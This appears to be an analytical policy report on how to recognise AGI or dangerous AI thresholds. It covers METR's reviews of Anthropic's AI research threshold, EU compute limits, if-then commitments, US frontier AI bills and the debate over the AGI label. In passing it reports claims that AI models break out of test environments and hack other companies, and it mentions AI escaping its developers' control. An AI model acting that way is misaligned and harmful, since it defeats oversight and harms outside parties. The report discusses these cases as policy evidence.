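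The models may still have helped. People with access to them did better on four of the five individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without access, though chance could explain a gap of that size. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of the success rate.

The trial also took place in the summer of 2025, and the results appeared about half a year later, when newer models were already in use. A laboratory trial is better evidence about real danger than an exam, but companies have usually replaced the tested model by the time the results appear.

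### AI research: a threshold of two

Anthropic's threshold for AI research covers models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached that threshold. The company's automated tests were saturated, so it based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

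METR (2026) found the survey to be weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", but that mistake alone makes little difference. If 16 randomly chosen employees all say no, the result can't rule out that up to 17% of their colleagues would say yes, and with 15 employees the figure is 18%. The more important question is whether employees can judge such a thing at all, and a larger survey wouldn't resolve that.

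METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field.

METR's tests also soon reached their limit. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. It still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on one demanding task, plus a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. It judged the model a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

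In its May review, METR had also complained that Anthropic overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before it could do all of it. Anthropic's policy from July 2026 covers that case, with two conditions that Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from something else, such as more computing power.

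By Cotra's rough calculation, researchers' labour would have to become about ten times as productive to double the pace of progress. Cotra assumes that progress depends on both computing power and better methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. If finding better methods depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, its speed varies with the square root of labour, so labour would have to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve. Staff estimates, however, have the weakness that METR pointed out in May.

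A numerical threshold ought to be easier to apply than a survey. Yet people gave different verdicts on it, or on closely related questions, within ten weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Who | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| September 1 | Anthropic, on Mythos 5.1 | Not crossed |
| Early November | Anthropic, in a filing for investors | "May imminently meet" it |
| November 5 | METR, on Anthropic's models of July 15 | Plausibly past the early warning threshold, though the risk was low |
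| November 6 | Cotra | Apparently already crossed |
| November 9 | Anthropic, on Mythos 5.2 | Not crossed |

METR's verdict on the July models comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

One reason for the disagreement is that the best estimate is almost exactly at the threshold of 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the uncertainty is symmetrical in proportional terms, the middle of that range is 1.97, so the chance that the true figure is above 2 is just under one half.

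The definition is also open to dispute. METR compared recent progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, which may differ. METR attributes most but not all of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic's system card requires a doubling that is itself attributable to AI, whereas Cotra's summary requires a doubling of which AI is the plausible cause. If progress is 2.1 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it 1.88 times as fast. Progress would then have crossed the threshold in Cotra's summary but not the one in the system card.

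Outsiders can't settle the dispute because they can't see most of the key evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have produced agreement.

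Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have declared the threshold crossed in November. He says the company generally gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes", though its decisions are usually good.

Anthropic has moved away from yes-or-no verdicts. Since February 2026, its policy has put less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on the overall risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of an earlier system card. The Mythos 5.1 card adds that Anthropic may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards for models beyond it are already in place.

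### Dates and training compute

The April 2026 contract uses dates, so nobody has to decide whether AGI has arrived. OpenAI's payments will stop after 2030 at the latest, regardless of what AI can do by then.

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is almost as easy to check and is somewhat related to ability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks and reporting serious incidents.

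A common estimate of training compute is six calculations per parameter per token of training text. Llama 3.1, one of the models in the 2025 Turing test experiment, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Training Llama 3.1 therefore took nearly four times the threshold of 10^25 calculations. Meta could have worked this out before training began, and nobody needed to test the model. A company with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, would reach 10^25 in just under three days. Developers can therefore predict whether a model will cross the threshold, and the Act requires them to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that it will, even if they haven't finished training it.

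The line is a convention, like the age of legal adulthood. California's law on frontier AI sets it at 10^26 training operations, which the same company would reach after 29 days. No known change in a model's abilities happens at either number.

The connection between compute and ability also weakens over time. If better methods let developers reach the same ability with a third of the compute each year, a model that needed 10^25 calculations in 2024 would need only about 1.1 × 10^24 in 2026, well below the European compute threshold. Training compute also excludes the calculations a model does while answering, which can make a large difference to its performance, as o3's result on ARC-AGI-1 showed.

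Microsoft and OpenAI also set a measurable limit, on compute, even though their contract relied on experts to recognise AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before anyone had declared it, but only within compute thresholds far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

The AI Act uses dates too. Its duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The Act also leaves room for judgement. A developer whose model is over the compute threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable, using evidence such as test results and the number of users.

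## What should come first: governance, alignment work or public debate

The European Union put its AI rules into force without waiting for anyone to decide whether AGI exists. Whether other governments can wait depends on how people would recognise the threshold. If one good test could reveal it, a government could plan its response now and act when a system passes. If only broad evidence can, rules and alignment work (research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend) have to start before anybody is sure. People who think no threshold matters would rather steadily improve society's ability to cope with whatever AI does. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig believe AGI arrived in 2023, and if they are right, the public debate about it is three years late.

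### Commitments that wait for a test

In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Holden Karnofsky described if-then commitments. A company or government promises to have certain safeguards in place if an AI model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. One of his examples is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that customers couldn't easily get that help from it.

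People who disagree about the future can still agree on a promise like this. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million. A sceptic who sees a 2% chance of ever needing it expects the promise to cost $2 million, and may sign to avoid a dispute. Someone who expects the ability next year signs because the safeguard will be ready. The developer also learns from the promise what to test for and what to build in the meantime.

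The company thresholds in the previous section are commitments of this kind. Companies usually set them out in safety frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish these frameworks, even though the US federal government has opposed state rules on frontier AI (the most capable models).

Karnofsky's triggers are specific abilities. A promise that depended on AGI instead would be open to every dispute about what AGI is, and the people bound by it would have a reason to prolong the dispute. Fletcher and Khan (2026) make this point in *Pathways to AGI* about the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, arguing that such a threshold may reward delay, ambiguity and shifting definitions. The same could happen with a narrower trigger if crossing it is expensive and the company does its own testing.

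The "then" half also needs work in advance. In July 2026, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Developers would therefore have to build the switch before anyone knew whether they would need it.

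If-then commitments work best for dangers that a test can detect before or soon after they appear. That condition is hard to meet even for narrow abilities. In 2025, a virology exam and a laboratory trial gave very different impressions of how much models could help a novice.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 governments, describes what happens when no such test is available. AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about the risks builds up slowly. A government that acts early may lock in measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If it waits for strong evidence, the harm may already have happened or become impossible to prevent. The report calls this the evidence dilemma. Its first edition gave student cheating as an example of a risk that went from negligible to widespread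 within a year.

Acting too early is easier to correct than acting too late. Rules often outlive the reasons for them, but a government can drop a testing requirement that proves pointless, whereas it can't recall a released pathogen or a stolen model. This favours acting early where the possible harm is irreversible and the measure is easy to undo.

Some people hope to avoid the dilemma by writing fewer fixed rules. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, quoted by Capitol Releases in support of one of the bills now before Congress, said that AI is hard to measure and "moves faster than any law can keep up with". He wants competing independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Verifiers could update their methods faster than Congress could amend a statute, but they would have the same difficulty measuring AI as everyone else.

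The case for starting early is perhaps strongest for alignment research. A government can order a company to suspend a model when the need arises, but developing a working alignment method may take years, and the research may fail. Early work is also limited because researchers can study only existing models, and a method that controls those may not control much more capable ones.

### The bills before Congress

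*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three substantial proposals on frontier AI that US legislators had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
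| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Conditions for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | The government could require them |

None of the bills would require a declaration of AGI before the government could act. According to Hashim and colleagues, the government's power to block a model would depend on how dangerous the model is, so it could cover a narrow system but might not cover a general one. The sponsors mostly argue from recent events. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. In September, Schiff wrote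 in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the country was hurtling "towards AGI and the unknown" and that Congress couldn't wait.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of the company's research. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Liability has the advantage that courts can judge harm that has already happened, without forecasting a threshold. But a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

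### How long a government can wait

Waiting for recognition works only if

recognition lag + time to put safeguards in place < time from the crossing to serious harm

This estimate assumes that recognising the threshold takes nine months, roughly how long a single new model took to reveal a change of pace in the second section's example. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the act as soon as people recognised the threshold, most of the safeguards would begin 27 months after the crossing. At the pace METR measured in early 2026, AI's time horizon would double nearly eight times in that period, so systems would be handling software tasks about 200 times as long as at the crossing.

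Congress rarely passes legislation quickly. The FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as fast for Congress, but introducing a bill is an early step. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

A law can also be in force without having much effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the strength of a testing requirement depends on whether CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

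The next table adds two assumptions: Congress takes six months to pass a law, and an official with emergency powers takes one month to use them.

| Position at the moment of crossing | Recognition lag | Further delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 9 months | 24 months | 33 months |
| A law ready for an immediate vote | 9 months | 18 months | 27 months |
| Emergency powers in force | 9 months | 1 month | 10 months |
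| Safeguards already running | Doesn't matter | None | 0 months |

The third row resembles the period just after the SAFE AI Act passes. The act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, so passing it before a model crosses the threshold would save a lot of time even if the act's other measures had not started. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, the other measures would begin in July 2028.

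Nobody knows how long after a threshold is crossed harm would follow, and the delay must differ greatly between thresholds. If AGI arrived in 2023, three years have passed without the catastrophe some people expected from it. For a threshold such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, the delay might last only until somebody tries to make one.

A government can gain time by acting on an earlier warning sign. Suppose serious harm would follow six months after the crossing. With a total delay of 27 months, the sign has to appear at least 21 months before the crossing. The time horizon would double six times in that period, growing by a factor of 64. If the crossing came at a horizon of one working month (167 hours), the government would have to react at about 2.6 hours, close to what GPT-5 managed in August 2025. With a delay of 10 months, it could wait until about 76 hours.

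A government that prepares slowly therefore has to react to much weaker systems, most of which will turn out to be harmless. If it prepared faster, it could react later, but METR's tasks were unreliable above 16 hours in May, so somebody would first have to build a test that can measure 76 hours.

### What a false alarm costs

Suppose that 5 of the next 100 models are dangerous, and that a cautious test flags all five along with 20 harmless ones. Four in five alarms are then false. If each alarm leads to an extra month of testing, the 20 harmless models each go through an unnecessary month, which is a modest burden for catching all five dangerous ones. But if each alarm leads to a permanent ban, society loses 20 useful models.

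False alarms also make people less willing to respond to later warnings. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. OpenAI released the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, but critics still bring it up when a company calls a model too dangerous to release.

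Aguilera Briones notes that a definition meant to trigger early protection can reasonably tolerate false positives, but one that settles a public dispute or a contract can't. A single threshold will therefore serve both purposes badly.

Alarms about AGI would be especially wasteful if they led to no specific action. To use Yudkowsky's fire-alarm analogy, people need to know how to get out as well as that the alarm is real.

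### Resilience without a threshold

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts opinions by whether people take seriously AI's potential to transform society, and by whether they take seriously the obstacles between a new capability and its effects.

Many AI executives say yes to the first question and no to the second, because they expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Some of the industry's strongest critics expect the same, so they concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people recognise the obstacles but treat existing professions and institutions as fixed, and want to fit AI around them. Kapoor and colleagues say yes to both questions, and think too few people have worked out what follows from that position.

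Their main example is medicine. An enthusiast may predict that AI will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic may reply that drug discovery isn't the bottleneck because clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept the sceptic's point, but think the useful question is whether regulators can make trials faster without making them less safe. Precautions that block useful systems also do harm, though this harm is harder to see. Kapoor and colleagues warn against defending the status quo for its own sake, and cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

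On this view, alignment is one defence among several, and resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, is the most neglected. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* gives examples: protective equipment, indoor air cleaning, medical countermeasures, and help with cybersecurity for important organisations that can't afford much of it. Most of these would be worth having anyway. An air filter works on both ordinary flu viruses and engineered ones, so people can install one without first deciding whether AGI exists.

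In the timing condition, resilience lengthens the time between crossing the threshold and serious harm. If better ventilation and faster vaccines extended that time from six months to eighteen, a government that needed ten months to act with emergency powers would act in time. But resilience takes time to build, since refitting a country's buildings takes years. It also protects against some dangers much better than others. Clean air, for example, offers no protection against an AI system that its developers can no longer control.

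In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor advised policymakers to work on spreading AI productively and safely, including the AI that already exists, while watching for AI that improves its own successors. Kapoor and colleagues now plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research. They report that in the first round, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. So even the people least interested in an AGI threshold are watching for one change that could make their advice inadequate.

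Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly describes the public conversation as concrete about building more capable systems and aligning them, but vague about preparing society for either.

### Whether the definition has to come first

The title of Aguilera Briones's paper, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, seems to put agreement on a definition ahead of everything else. As the first section described, the paper's families of definition led to different conclusions about one claim. The paper also rates a leading example of each family by how well it would serve as a public standard.

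| Definition | Testable | Requires breadth | Clear about autonomy | Clear about the comparison | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at many tasks | Partly | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| DeepMind's levels | Partly | High | High | Partly | Partly |
| The Hendrycks battery | High | High | Partly | High | Partly |
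| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partly | High | Partly |

None of these standards is very stable. For example, scores on the second version of ARC-AGI aren't comparable with scores on the first. Beating people at many tasks is the definition that most easily supports a claim that AGI has arrived, but it is also the weakest standard, because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks afterwards.

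A good definition can still work badly if the wrong people control it. Aguilera Briones asks who wrote the definition, who certifies that a system meets it, who gains from that verdict, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may revise the definition. Most countries have no part in any of this. The 19 countries in one Latin American index produce 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of its investment in AI, and they largely regulate with categories that others wrote. A government needs enough expertise to examine an imported definition, dispute it, and refuse a revision that doesn't suit its public, though Aguilera Briones doesn't want every country to invent its own.

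Aguilera Briones claims less than the paper's title suggests. A definition has to come first only where something depends on the label, such as a contract, a law or a public announcement that AGI has arrived. Aguilera Briones says explicitly that research on deceptive behaviour, human oversight and catastrophic capabilities can go ahead without a definition. That seems right, because a team trying to stop a model from deceiving its users doesn't need to know whether the model is general. This removes most of the case for settling the definition before doing anything else.

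The questions about control are useful even for laws that never mention AGI. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would both write the safety standards and test models against them. The other two bills would leave testing to independent organisations, so much would depend on who chooses and pays those organisations.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner would drop the label altogether. Her reason resembles Irving's comparison with the drive to the Bay Area: the term pointed in a useful direction from far away, but AI is now too close for that. In her view, people who expect a dramatic change should name the milestone that would cause it and explain why. She gives four examples:

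- Fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion.
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause massive and permanent job losses.
- Self-sufficient AI, the milestone that Cotra proposed.
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how people treat it.

Naming the milestone also helps to decide what should come first. If automated research could speed up AI within months, limits on that research and any alignment method that the next models will depend on have to be in place beforehand. Job losses would probably spread more slowly, so a government could adjust unemployment insurance and retraining as evidence came in. No agreed test for moral status exists, so philosophers and the public would have to argue about how to treat a system that might deserve consideration, and they could start long before anyone built one.

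Toner's approach doesn't remove every dispute, as the conflicting verdicts on Anthropic's threshold for AI research showed. But more measurement could narrow a disagreement about the pace of progress, though it wouldn't settle whether intelligence requires goals of one's own.

### An overdue debate, or a distraction

If Chen and his colleagues are right that AGI already exists, it is too late for the public to debate whether to build it, but people can still debate who should control it, what work it should do and how much further companies should go. These questions matter even if Chen and his colleagues are wrong, because a person who loses a job to an AI system has the same interest in the answers whether or not philosophers call the system general.

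Hanna and Bender think talk of AGI makes such a debate harder. They call this talk a cover for abandoning the current social contract, because it encourages people to neglect problems they could work on now in favour of a technology that will supposedly solve everything. They cite Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who said AI's climate emissions needn't worry us because AGI will solve climate change. They also argue that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025.

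The Schmidt example is fair, since a promise about the future is a poor reason to ignore present emissions. The ban is a less clear example, because the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 that July. Concern about very advanced AI is also a large part of the purpose of the three bills of late 2026, yet none of them would override stronger state laws. At least in Congress, alarm about the future seems to have strengthened the case for rules that also apply to present harms, such as AI agents hacking other companies.

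In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI causing a catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured concern, however. Legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets, so talk of AGI could still draw money and staff away from present problems.

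Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argues that much of the political left has decided to hate, mock and ignore AI, and has ceded the debate to the right. People who dismiss AGI as marketing may then have little influence over rules affecting the jobs and public services they want to protect.

Despite their difference in tone, the two camps both object to vague labels. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects even to the term "AI", because it lumps together programs that predict protein shapes, translate text and match photographs of faces. Toner takes the dangers of advanced AI far more seriously, but also wants people to drop a vague label and say which system they mean and what it would do. A legislature that followed this advice could hold hearings on automated hiring and automated AI research without taking a position on AGI.
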